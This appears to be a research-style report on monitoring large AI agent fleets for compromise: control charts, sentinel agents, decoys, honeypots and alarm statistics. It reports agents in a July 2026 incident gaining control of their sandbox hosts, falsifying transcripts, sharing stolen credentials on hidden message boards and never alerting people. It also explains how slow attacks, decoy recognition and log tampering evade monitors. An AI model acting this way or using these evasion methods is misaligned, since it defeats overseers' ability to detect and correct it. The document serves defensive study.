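There is also a proof that, under certain assumptions, a slow enough attack can shift the agents' answers while barely raising the alarm rate. The attack spreads the same number of bad answers over a longer time. For example, if an attack needs 100 bad answers and the baseline covers 200 rounds, a 200-round attack puts all 100 in one baseline period, while a 20,000-round attack puts about one in each. The chart compares only the latest reading with the baseline period before it, so the visible change shrinks towards zero as the attack gets longer, although the total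 effect stays the same.

The proof requires enough harmful agents to make the effect reliable, and it covers only shifts below a certain size. It also assumes that normal readings are independent and that their distribution never changes. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true even in their own simulations, but say the results extend to some less strict conditions. The proof makes further assumptions about how strongly bad answers move the readings, without deriving them from how agents actually behave.

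They conclude from these results that there is a trade-off between learning and security, because fixed baselines raise alarms over legitimate learning, while moving baselines can adapt to gradual harm without raising one. They also state that a fixed baseline detects harmful drift, but they prove only the two failures. In practice, a chart with a fixed baseline can miss a harmful change that stays within its limits.

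Helm and colleagues' broader claim, that no monitoring method can allow all legitimate learning and also catch every attacker, is a conjecture. The idea that for any particular slow attack, someone could design a detector that catches it is also a conjecture. Sensors that also record tool calls or changes to an agent's memory might catch gradual harm earlier. They expect the same trade-off with these sensors but have not shown it.

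### Cumulative sums and preserved baselines

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that an ordinary chart would ignore. In its one-sided form, the running total after each reading x is

C_new = max(0, C_old + x − m − a)

where m is the baseline mean and a is an allowance for normal variation. The chart raises an alarm when C passes a threshold.

Suppose the host's credential requests rise from 50 an hour to 54 and stay there. On the ordinary chart, 54 is below the limit of 59.4, so the first alarm would take about a day on average. With an allowance of 1.5 and a threshold of 15, the cumulative sum grows by about 2.5 an hour and reaches the threshold after about six hours.

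A moving baseline removes most of this advantage. If the chart calculates the mean from the last eight hours, the mean catches up with the new level. The sum grows by 2.5 in the first hour, 2.0 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and stops at about 7.5, which is half the threshold. Helm and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and add that an attacker can keep the sum from growing at all by making each step smaller than the allowance. They suggest running an ordinary chart and a cumulative-sum chart together, because an attack timed to evade one may not evade the other. They did not simulate a cumulative-sum chart, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

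Preserving an old baseline prevents absorption but brings back the false alarms. It also depends on the fleet having been uncompromised when the company recorded the baseline. Helm and colleagues note that an attacker active during the reference period shapes the standard used to judge later behaviour.

A company could keep both baselines and have a person review any gap between them instead of triggering an automatic alarm. In the slow attack on the host, the moving mean would reach about 69 requests an hour after 100 hours, while the preserved mean would still be 50. The reviewer could check whether the number of tickets had also risen by nearly 40%. This would limit how long gradual change could continue unexamined, but someone would have to review the gap regularly, and an attacker could still hide behind a genuine increase in work.

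### Watching 100 agents out of 100,000

Helm and colleagues have tested monitoring a subset of agents, but only in simulation and under favourable conditions. They simulated fleets of up to 100,000 agents, using the simple rule in place of a language model. In fleets of more than 100, the monitor queried a fixed panel of 100 agents, chosen to include at least one harmful agent. The attacks built up over 1,600 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting 30 times with harmful agents and 30 times without.

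In one setting, 100 of the 100,000 agents were harmful and each agent was connected to about 1,000 others. By the end, 57% of the other 99,900 agents had the planted phrase in memory. The chart raised alarms only 0.65 times as often as in matching runs without an attack.

The monitor was watching affected agents but did not raise more alarms, because the moving baseline absorbed the change. The panel included a harmful agent from the start, although a randomly chosen panel of 100 would have included one only about 10% of the time. By the end, even a random panel would have contained more than 50 agents that had stored the planted phrase.

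When the agents shared 50 questions instead of 500, a single harmful agent spread the phrase to every other agent, whatever the size of the fleet. In fleets of 1,000 or more agents, alarms rose to between 1.4 and 1.8 times their normal rate. This increase is measurable over many runs, but an operator, who has only one fleet, would struggle to notice it.

In several other settings where the phrase reached most agents, the chart raised between one and four alarms in 4,800 checks, compared with none or one without an attack. These are too few alarms to establish a real difference. Helm and colleagues also did not vary the panel's size in the large fleets or compare a panel with questioning every agent, so the simulations can't show how much information a panel loses.

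### Agents that read other agents' messages

Control charts track changes in numbers. A monitor can instead read the messages that agents send each other and judge their content. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) proposes separate monitoring agents that report to a coordinator, which can isolate a suspected agent.

A sentinel can run beside one agent, sit between the agents and their shared channel, or monitor the channel without interrupting it. The third position gives the widest view and adds no delay, but other agents may have read a message before the sentinel can raise an alert. Operators can also combine these positions.

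Gosmar and Dahl built a listener and tested its detection methods on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. To make the harmless half difficult to tell from attacks, they included authorised data exports and quotations of attacks.

| Method | Attacks detected | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four text rules | 26% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B, a language model | 84% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 12B plus rules and a behavioural check | 84% | 17% |
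| Qwen3 8B, a smaller language model | 43% | 2% |

The rules caught no attacks that Gemma had missed and added false alarms. Much of the gap between the two models came from their alarm thresholds. After Gosmar and Dahl adjusted Qwen's threshold using half of the messages, it detected 69% of the attacks in the other half, up from 40% at the default setting. The share of harmless messages it flagged rose from 1.6% to 4.1%.

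The behavioural check looks for bursts, repeated questions and messages of unusual length, regardless of what the messages mean. In a separate test of 100 longer conversations, it caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones. It also flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that its output should inform a language model or the coordinator rather than be the sole basis for a decision.

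Reading every message is also slow, since Gemma took about 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop. If each of the software company's 10,000 agents sent one message an hour, the company would need at least 27 such laptops to keep up, and an 11% false alarm rate would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The tests did not cover agents that collude or attacks that are visible only when several agents' messages are compared, although catching these is among the main reasons to let a monitor read the whole channel. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may also share their weaknesses.

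### Combining weak signals on one machine

A hijacked agent may send no suspicious messages, but its host still records the programs it starts and the services it contacts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for Windows computers that combines several such records to find agents that employees run without approval. The detector does not try to determine whether an agent has been compromised, but the experiments show what can be detected from behaviour alone.

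They describe the problem of the "behavioural twin". One program asks an AI service what to do and runs the commands it receives, while another contacts an ordinary software library and runs similar commands. If both start the same programs and open connections in the same pattern, only the identity of the service distinguishes them, so a detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both or neither.

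Their program, Agent Detector, therefore looks for a connection to a known AI service and for signs that the connected program is also running commands. It adds evidence from installed software, configuration files and the history of recently used programs. Canale and Soulis compared it with three simpler detectors on 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary workloads, including three twins. The table gives the majority result of five runs:

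| Detector | Agents detected | Ordinary workloads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Script that has a secure web connection and runs commands | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Any program that has a secure web connection and runs commands | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They corrected the program after it failed some of the same tests, it detected two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and the scans began seconds after each agent started.

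Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector identifies them by checking which names the computer has recently looked up. Windows keeps these names for only one to five minutes, and the detector normally scans once an hour, so it will usually miss an agent that holds one connection open to such a service. In another test, an agent that connected intermittently showed up in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

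The twin argument applies even more strongly to compromised agents. An honest agent and a hijacked one may be the same program, with the same model and email tool. A monitor can't tell them apart by which service they contact, but it might by who receives the email. Rassul and Rashid's list of approved bank accounts works because it is used to check who receives the money, not whether making a transfer is unusual.

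### Agents missing from the inventory

An organisation can build baselines only for the agents it knows about. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of its own customers, in which security teams could see only about a third of their organisation's AI use. The same vendor examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found at least one MCP server in just over half, with some servers missing from the central inventory. The vendor sells discovery tools and benefits if the gap looks large, so its figures are weak evidence of the gap's exact size.

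Suppose the software company has 30,000 agents but lists only 10,000. It cannot place sensors on agents it doesn't know about. If 1% of the listed agents are compromised, placing sensors on 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of including a compromised one. If all the compromised agents are unlisted, the chance is zero, and the lack of alerts would be falsely reassuring.

Unlisted agents also distort the baselines of shared services. For example, the host that averages 50 credential requests an hour has a standard deviation of 3.1. If unlisted agents on the host add an average of 15 requests with a standard deviation of 8, the combined mean is 65 and the standard deviation is about 8.6. This raises the upper limit from 59 to about 91. A compromised agent could then add 20 requests an hour without usually raising an alarm, although the same increase would have exceeded the limit for the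 listed agents alone.

The inventory may become outdated faster when agents can create other agents and automated tools. Canale and Soulis model this with three quantities: the share of unapproved tools that the organisation removes each month (δ), the share that can create further tools (φ), and the number each of those creates per month (σ). The total grows exponentially when

σφ > δ

If a company removed 5% of the tools each month and 10% of them could create others, the number of tools would grow exponentially once each tool in that 10% created more than one new tool every two months. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of the real creation rate, so the model shows only that such growth is a risk.

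### Signals visible from outside

Outside observers have no access to an organisation's inventory or internal logs. From 14 expert interviews and a review of the literature, Bollinger and colleagues identified 12 signals that such observers might use and rated each one. Five of them show the range:

| Signal | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
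| Work far beyond what a task requires, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or copies of an AI system on other machines | Low | High |
| Activity without human breaks | Medium | Low |

The first signal has the most evidence. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched more than 183,000 conversations that users shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. The evidence comes from conversations and interaction logs and does not prove that any system escaped control. Because users choose what to share, it also can't be used to estimate a rate for all AI use.

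One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The reasoning is that the most capable models need large groups of specialised processors, which only a few providers operate. But an agent running a smaller model on its own hardware produces no such traffic. Legitimate use is also now so common that only unusual volume or timing stands out. A legitimately deployed AI system is even harder to catch from outside, because all its access is authorised.

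The ratings are expert judgements. Bollinger and colleagues did not test them against known compromises and describe their frameworks as exploratory. They published in June 2026 and wrote that no loss-of-control incident had been confirmed.

Some of their interviewees doubted the whole approach. An AI security engineer who had tried to automate the detection of unusual server and browser activity said, "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better. A software engineer thought that looking for technical differences between agents and people was futile, and recommended monitoring agents with the methods security teams already use against human attackers. Another suggestion was to focus on whether the agents' output is harmful. For a coding agent that damages only the file it is editing, that means reviewing and testing the code before release.

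## What changes when the suspect is the agent itself?

Much of the evidence that exposes an outside intruder is weaker when the suspect is one of the organisation's own agents. The agent logs in with valid credentials, and it writes part of the record that investigators would later check. An organisation therefore needs sensors that keep their own records, which the agent can't change. It also has to plan for the possibility that thousands of its agents are copies of one model.

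### Valid credentials

A company can often spot a stolen password because someone uses it from an unfamiliar machine or at an odd hour. A hijacked agent gives no such clue because it runs on the same host as before, with the same account and keys. A valid login is equally likely from a compromised agent and an honest one, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

The agents behind the July 2026 incident had access of this kind. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had given its agents a shared credential for Artifactory, the repository from which they installed software packages. In May, agents used that credential to build an early message board without exploiting any vulnerability. A login check would have passed all of them. Because many workloads used the same credential, it could not by itself show which agent had written a message.

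Giving each agent its own identity solves the second problem, as long as the agent can't choose the name that the sensor records. The gateway in *Optional Traps* identified clients by their network connection and ignored any claim in a request that the client was forwarding for someone else. When a blocked client made such a claim to pass under another identity, the gateway still refused it.

Names that agents give themselves are much less reliable. METR describes an agent on the July message board that accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them posted public keys. But METR also found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature shows only who sent a message, not whether the sender had permission to do what it describes.

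A more useful check is whether the task needed the access. Suppose one of the software company's agents has a ticket about a wrongly formatted date and requests the key for publishing releases. The agent has permission to use the key, so the credential store supplies it. A sensor that can see both the ticket and the request could flag the mismatch. It would also flag some honest agents, because fixing a small bug sometimes requires changes in unexpected places.

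### When exploring is part of the job

How strongly a decoy alert suggests compromise depends on how much more often compromised agents touch the decoy than honest ones do. Suppose a decoy on an office network catches 60% of intruders, while 0.1% of employees touch it by mistake in the same period. An intruder is then 600 times as likely to touch it as an employee. If the company places the decoy among its AI agents, it might still catch 60% of the compromised ones, but 5% of the honest ones might touch it while searching for files. A compromised agent would then be only 12 times as likely to touch it as an honest one, so each alert would be much weaker evidence. These rates are invented, but *Optional Traps* reaches a similar conclusion after its legitimate agent used a decoy. It recommends treating the use of a decoy by an AI agent as "high-signal but not conclusive".

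Agents explore most when they are stuck. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the July incident had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

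An agent's behavior is hard to interpret when its task is blocked. An honest agent that lacks a file may look in many places and touch a decoy along the way, but the July agents also began to break rules when their tasks were blocked. Without asking the agents, a company could use its own task system to record which ones are stuck and for how long, and watch those more closely.

### Decoys that an agent can read about

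An agent inside the fleet may be able to look up which tools and files are fake, while an outsider has to discover them. For example, the settings of a developer's own agent disable Zeltser's decoy server. If the agent can read those settings, it can see which server the developer has singled out. Any list of things for honest agents to avoid has the same weakness.

An agent can also recognise a decoy by its default name. Munirathinam's open-source detector comes with five fake tools whose default names appear in the tool list the agent reads, so an operator should change the names.

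The surrounding system can also leak labels. In experiments by Roh and colleagues, the isolated copy's container names differed from the real application's. In seven runs, attackers that could execute code were able to see these names.

The honeyword scheme is a better model, because only a separate server records which entries are real. A company could likewise leave decoys unmarked in the agents' environment and keep the list of decoys with the monitoring team. This would cause more false alarms, since honest agents would have no instruction to avoid them.

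### The transcript as testimony

An agent's transcript records its reasoning, its tool calls and the results it received. It is the most detailed account of what the agent did, but in the July incident some agents falsified parts of theirs. METR evaluated about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 7% contained false entries. At least 96 showed clear evidence that the recorded tool use did not match what had happened. All the falsification METR found was small in scale and easy to spot, but METR can't rule out subtler cases that it missed.

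OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The two may be describing different records, if the graders and monitors use logs made at another point in the system. OpenAI may also mean that no agent changed a log after the system had written it, which would be compatible with METR's finding because a log can accurately record a result that was already false. METR found that some agents tried to change earlier entries, but found no case in which one succeeded. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check its claims, so the difference remains unexplained.

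The 7% figure comes from transcripts that OpenAI selected because they showed contact with the message board or signs of the intrusion, so it is not a general rate of falsification for AI agents. The agents also had an unusual motive. They believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, though OpenAI was not using one. In every case METR saw, agents that discussed tampering wanted to fool the scorer, not a person. Their motive matters less to an investigator than their success, because a false entry also misleads a person.

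Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' containers had reset, so a gap in a transcript does not prove tampering.

An agent can also mislead without altering any log. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents, includes a security task in which the agent had to revoke credentials. In one run, the agent recognised a conflict in the task but still falsely reported that the revocation was complete. This is an illustrative case from tests that gave agents an incentive to deceive, which raised the rate of deception in all three types of task. A company that asks an agent to revoke a leaked key should test whether the key still works instead of relying on the agent's answer.

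Transcripts remain valuable despite these problems. In the July incident, agents often stated their plans openly in their reasoning. They seemed uninterested in altering this reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR learned most of what it knows about the agents' motives from it. Investigators can treat a transcript like a suspect's statement. It may be detailed and largely true, but they need to check it against evidence the agent did not write.

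### Records outside the agent's reach

We need independent records because a compromised agent that can write anything it likes in a record can write what an honest agent would have written. The record then looks the same whether or not the agent is compromised. To be useful, a record has to contain something that the agent does not control.

The safest place to make such a record is where the action takes effect. The software company's credential store can log each request when it arrives, whatever the agent's transcript contains. Similarly, a network gateway can log connections, and a package cache can log the files that agents read or write.

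The company then has to protect the stored record. *Optional Traps* used a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes entry 40, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow. But *Optional Traps* notes that its logs were unsigned, so anyone able to replace the whole log could recalculate every code and produce a consistent false log. To detect this, the company could regularly send the latest code to a separate system that the agents can't change. A rewritten log would then fail to match the codes already stored there.

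Whether something is out of an agent's reach depends on the permissions the agent can gain as well as those it starts with. According to OpenAI, one agent obtained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July, and agents later gained the same control over an underlying worker machine. Once an agent has that control, an operator can no longer trust a sensor on the same machine. Records the sensor sent elsewhere beforehand are still good evidence, so sensors should send their records immediately. The receiving system should also raise an alert when a sensor stops reporting, although an ordinary crash would trigger the same alert.

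OpenAI says it is adding sensors on hosts and monitoring identity requests, networks and the systems that manage its machines. It is also adding "deception-based tripwires" and wants its controls to be independent, so that an agent has to defeat several at once. These are plans and recent changes, and OpenAI has not published results for the tripwires.

Two independent records of agents' activity are especially useful together because comparing them can reveal omissions and false entries. METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the repository's copy of the message board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, METR estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A company could run the same comparison every day. If the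 credential store logged 46 requests from one agent and the agent's transcript showed 45, someone could look for the missing one. The comparison would not catch an agent that openly misused its access.

### Copies of one model

If a planted ticket hijacks one agent, the first suspects are the other agents that run the same model and have read the same ticket. A fault in one copy of a model is much stronger evidence about the other copies than one employee's misconduct is about their colleagues, although the other copies may never meet the conditions that trigger the fault. OpenAI eventually stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the July attack, and of models derived from that model, instead of dealing only with the agents that had taken part.

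Knowledge can also pass between copies. On the July message board, agents shared credentials and methods directly, and an agent that recognised a decoy could have warned the others the same way. Agents can also leave information that later agents find. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access using key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the repository.

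Deleting such leftovers may not be enough if the model has learned from them. OpenAI replaced the repository on 6 July, which erased the old messages, but agents had set up a new board by 8 July. Their model had been trained while the earlier board was available. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea more obvious to the agents. A model might similarly learn to avoid a type of decoy that it met often in training, though none of this evidence tests that.

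Shared memory is a simpler route. The attack framework ARTEX keeps a database across tasks. Roh and colleagues found that its tools returned records from other tasks in 147 of 176 recorded runs. In 22 of those runs, the records came from an earlier attack on the same vulnerability. The researchers could not tell whether this helped the attacker or misled it. Their main result held when they excluded the tasks where they had identified such carry-over.

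A decoy that agents have learned to recognize is worse than no decoy if the company still treats a lack of alerts from it as reassuring. The company could check for this by adding fresh decoys beside old ones of the same kind. If agents touch the fresh ones much more often, they have probably learned to avoid the old ones.

A monitor can share the faults of the agents it watches. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. About 5% of the attacking agents had run the same model. METR found that the analysis agents often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so their summaries may have been too charitable about deception. METR did not notice the analysis agents lying, but it is not confident that it would have detected a lie.

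METR did not test whether a different model would have done better, but it thinks better prompts could partly reduce the problems. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on runs from the incident, a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Still, a company that uses one model for both work and monitoring should have people or a different model check a sample of the results.

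### Do agents recognise decoys?

Agents easily recognise crude decoys but recognise good ones much less often. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested this with imitations of 16 web applications. In most, a language model wrote the replies, while simpler ones followed fixed rules. The researchers gave the attacking agents a description of the application and a specific goal, such as changing an administrator's password, and told them that they might be facing a honeypot and could leave if they detected one.

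The agents identified the rule-based honeypots in an overwhelming share of runs, but the ones simulated by a language model only 24% of the time on average. Attempts to make the honeypots do more than imitate an application made them easier to recognise:

| Honeypot | Attacking agents | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Language model imitates the application | Average of all agents | 24% |
| Language model also tries to persuade the attacker that the application is secure | Average of all agents | 45% |
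| Language model also tries prompt injection | Average of all agents | 50% |
| Trapster, an existing product, with fixed rules | Gemini CLI only | 97% |
| Trapster with a language model | Gemini CLI only | 99% |

The Trapster results need some caution because its developers did not design it to imitate custom applications closely, and because Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also called many real applications honeypots. An agent that calls most systems honeypots will flag most decoys, even if it is poor at telling them apart from real systems.

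Agents usually gave inconsistencies as their reason, such as a reply that contradicted an earlier one. They also cited slow responses, as the language models took a median of 3 to 14 seconds to reply, depending on the model. A static decoy such as a canary key does not have this problem because it has nothing to simulate until someone uses it.

Instructions make a large difference to whether an agent recognizes a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* reports that Rouxii, an AI system for testing security, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues, and in 19% without them. Looking out for decoys does not seem to make attackers much less successful against real targets. When Vero and colleagues had the agents attack real applications, warning them about honeypots had no consistent effect on their success. Claude Code's success rate rose from 92.5%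 to 98.8%, while Gemini CLI's fell from 91.2% to 88.8%.

A tripwire's usefulness depends on when the agent recognises the decoy. A honeypot needs only one request to raise an alert, so an agent that recognises it after several requests has already triggered the alert. Even the rule-based honeypots in *Honeyval* received about 31 requests per run on average, compared with about 79 for the ones run by a language model. But an agent can read a canary key, become suspicious and never use it, so a company can't use the *Honeyval* results to estimate how often its own agents would avoid a planted key. The agents in those tests were also outside attackers whose task led them straight to the decoy.

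### Naming a trap and carrying on

Agents sometimes act on a decoy even after recognising it. Prinos and colleagues (2026, cited by Roh and colleagues) used questionnaires and found that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. Answers to a questionnaire may not match what an agent does during a task, but Roh and colleagues saw something similar in attacks on working applications.

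They examined what ARTEX wrote about fake secrets planted in those applications. In 110 valid runs, it reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times. In 10 runs it called at least one item a decoy or trap, and in five of those it still reported another planted value as real. In one of the five, ARTEX tried a leaked administrator password, failed to log in, and concluded that the password was a decoy. It then reported a planted key from the same file as a real finding.

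ARTEX made these mistakes despite instructions to be sceptical. But Roh and colleagues did not reconstruct the order in which it encountered the items, and the classifications came from a single pass assisted by a language model. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against the same kind of defence.

An operator can use this unevenness by planting several dissimilar decoys. An agent that rejects a suspicious password may still try a key it finds elsewhere. If all the decoys share a format or a file, an agent that doubts one has reason to doubt the rest.

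### Can honest agents raise the alarm?

Honest agents see a lot that no sensor records, so they could in principle warn about compromised ones. If a planted ticket reached 1,000 of the software company's agents and 13 obeyed it, the other 987 would have read the same instructions. If each of them had an independent 1% chance of reporting the ticket, the company would be almost certain to receive at least one report. But if they all made the same decision, the chance of receiving any report could be as low as 1%.

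The July incident gives little reason to expect such reports by default. METR describes one agent that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that phase joined quickly, though many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

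Agents sometimes restrained each other. One proposed using a compromised account to email the owner of a private dataset and asked for consent on the board. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. However, the agent that objected had apparently also found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. An agent that refuses one harmful act therefore may not report reliably on others.

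No agent alerted a person. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no available way to contact anyone but didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One called for urgent containment after it found a private key in some logs, but its message went only to other agents.

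Zero reports in about 1,300 transcripts would normally imply a reporting rate below about 0.23%, with 95% confidence. That calculation treats each agent as a separate trial, but most ran the same model in similar conditions. The AI agents that searched the transcripts for METR may also have missed cases. The result is better read as one clear failure by one model that had no obvious way to report.

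A company could give its agents a reporting tool and tell them when to use it. It would have to expect some mistakes. One unnecessary report per 1,000 tickets would mean 100 a day in a fleet that handles 100,000 tickets daily. A compromised agent could also file false reports, including accusations against honest agents, so staff would need to check each report against records that neither the reporting agent nor any agent it accuses controls.

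None of the experiments above measured how often agents would use such a tool. When the company plants harmless test instructions to measure decoy contact, it could also count reports. It should run the test separately for each model it uses, because a high reporting rate in one model is weak evidence about another.

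## How far can an alarm be trusted, and what should it set off?

Most alarms in a large fleet will be false unless the sensors almost never misfire, because so few agents are compromised at any one time. Even a doubtful alarm can justify a quick, reversible step against one agent. Pausing every agent needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake would stop all the company's work.

### Why most alarms can be false

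The predictive value of an alarm is the chance that a real compromise caused it. Suppose that one of the software company's 10,000 agents is compromised each day and that the sensors detect 90% of compromises. Suppose too that each honest agent has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm each day. The company would then average 0.9 true alarms and about 10 false ones a day, so the predictive value would be 0.9/10.9, or about 8%.

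The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

predictive value = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, or the share of agents compromised each day, d is the share of compromises that the sensors detect, and f is the false-alarm rate. In this fleet, b is 1 in 10,000 and d is 90%, so the result depends almost entirely on f:

| False-alarm rate per agent per day | False alarms per day | Predictive value |
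|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Catching more compromises would barely raise an alarm's predictive value. In the first row, it would rise only to 9% if the sensors caught every compromise, but to 15% if the false-alarm rate were halved.

People tend to overlook the base rate when judging whether to trust an alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Its next example is a small computer network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events means that 66% of alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

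Axelsson's rates are per event, while the company's are per agent per day, which matters when comparing products. If each agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, a sensor that checks every call must raise no more than about one false alarm per 100 million calls to match the last row of the table.

Staff may ignore alarms long before the predictive value falls to 2%. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate half of all alarms being false, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already have lost faith in the alarm by then. He knew of no such experiments on computer intrusion detection. He also mentioned old advice that attackers should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could similarly strike a fleet just after a software update has set off a burst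 of false alarms.

### Several alarms at once

A second alarm can make the first far more credible. Suppose the company acts only when two different sensors flag the same agent on the same day, and each sensor has the detection and false-alarm rates from the example. If the sensors err independently, the predictive value rises from 8% to about 99%, while the share of compromises detected falls from 90% to 81%.

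However, errors from sensors on the same agent are often correlated, because an honest agent that is stuck may trip several sensors at once. If half of the honest agents that trip the first sensor also trip the second, the predictive value rises only to 14%.

Alarms from many agents are also more credible, because the base rate is higher during an outbreak. If an attack compromises 100 agents in a day, the company can expect about 90 true alarms alongside its usual 10 false ones, so about 90% of the alarms would be true. If false alarms are independent and average ten a day, 20 or more would occur on only about one day in 290. But false alarms can cluster too. A broken package cache could leave hundreds of uncompromised agents stuck on the same morning, so the security team should check for an ordinary shared cause before assuming an attack.

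### Claims of zero false positives

Some vendors claim these calculations don't apply to decoys. Decoy states in its product documentation that a well-behaved agent never triggers Decoy's fake tools, so any call is "signal, not noise". If f were really zero, every alarm would be true, however rare compromises were.

The product's design casts doubt on the claim. Its built-in fake tools include "read_file", "write_file", "execute_command" and "install_package", which sound like routine tasks for a coding agent, so an honest agent could easily pick one of them over the real tool. According to the documentation, the pause after an alert also expires by itself so that agents recover from false positives, which would be unnecessary if there were no false positives.

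Another vendor, Tracebit, also expects false alarms. Its *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) acknowledges that an organisation's approved coding agents will eventually trip a canary. In *Optional Traps*, a legitimate agent tripped one even though it already had a working key.

A company can test a vendor's claim with the 3/n rule from the sensor calculations. If n trials pass without an event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Suppose a vendor runs its decoys among 100 honest agents for 30 days and records no false alarms. That is 3,000 agent-days, so the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000 per agent-day, and the predictive value would then be only 8%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 agent-days without a false alarm, or 30 days across its whole fleet.

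### Steering approved agents away from decoys

Tracebit tries to prevent false alarms by steering approved agents away from its canaries. Customers list the coding agents they have approved, and at launch they could choose Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The product tags any remaining alert that involves AI as "sanctioned" or "unsanctioned".

There is a reasonable case for steering. Tracebit points out that coding agents run on engineers' laptops with real cloud credentials and read everything they can reach, including canaries. Without steering, alerts from approved agents could pile up until nobody acted on them. Security teams can also use the "unsanctioned" tag to find agents that employees are running without approval.

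If an attacker later hijacks an approved agent, the steering may keep it away from the decoys that would have exposed it. Zeltser's disabled decoy server has the same drawback.

Suppose that steering cuts the company's false alarms from ten a day to one but also keeps half of the detectable hijacked agents away from the decoys. The share of compromises detected then falls from 90% to 45%, and the number missed in a year rises from about 37 to about 200. A company that judged its decoys by predictive value alone would still count this as a success, because the predictive value rises from 8% to 31%.

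A tag doesn't remove the problem either, because it identifies the software, not what the agent is doing. A hijacked copy of Claude Code is still an approved product, so a company that automatically closes every "sanctioned" alert would miss most cases in which an attacker takes over one of its agents.

As a compromise, the company could steer most agents but leave a secret random sample alone. A sample of 1,000 unsteered agents would produce about one false alarm a day. It would almost certainly raise an alarm if an attack compromised 100 agents across the fleet, but it would have only a 9% chance of detecting a single hijacked agent. The company could also move decoys that honest agents touch often, which would reduce false alarms without exempting any agents.

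### What an alert reveals about its cause

An alert is much more useful if it helps the security team find the agent responsible. ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* recommends that the alert include which decoy was touched, where it was, and who and what accessed it. If the agent came from outside, the company may also want to know which model and software it was running.

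*Say Shibboleth* describes decoys that collect this information by requiring it in exchange for something an attacker wants, such as deployment keys. One fake MCP server requires every client to give the name of its model before a session opens. The agent must then write several documents, such as a risk assessment and a rollback note, before the server releases the keys.

The agents gave at least one false name in about 32% of runs, usually an outdated model or a placeholder. In one run, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 gave six outdated model names before giving its own. The researchers therefore listed the common false names in advance and took the first valid name that wasn't on the list. This rule identified the model correctly in 89% of runs, compared with 76% if they had trusted the first name.

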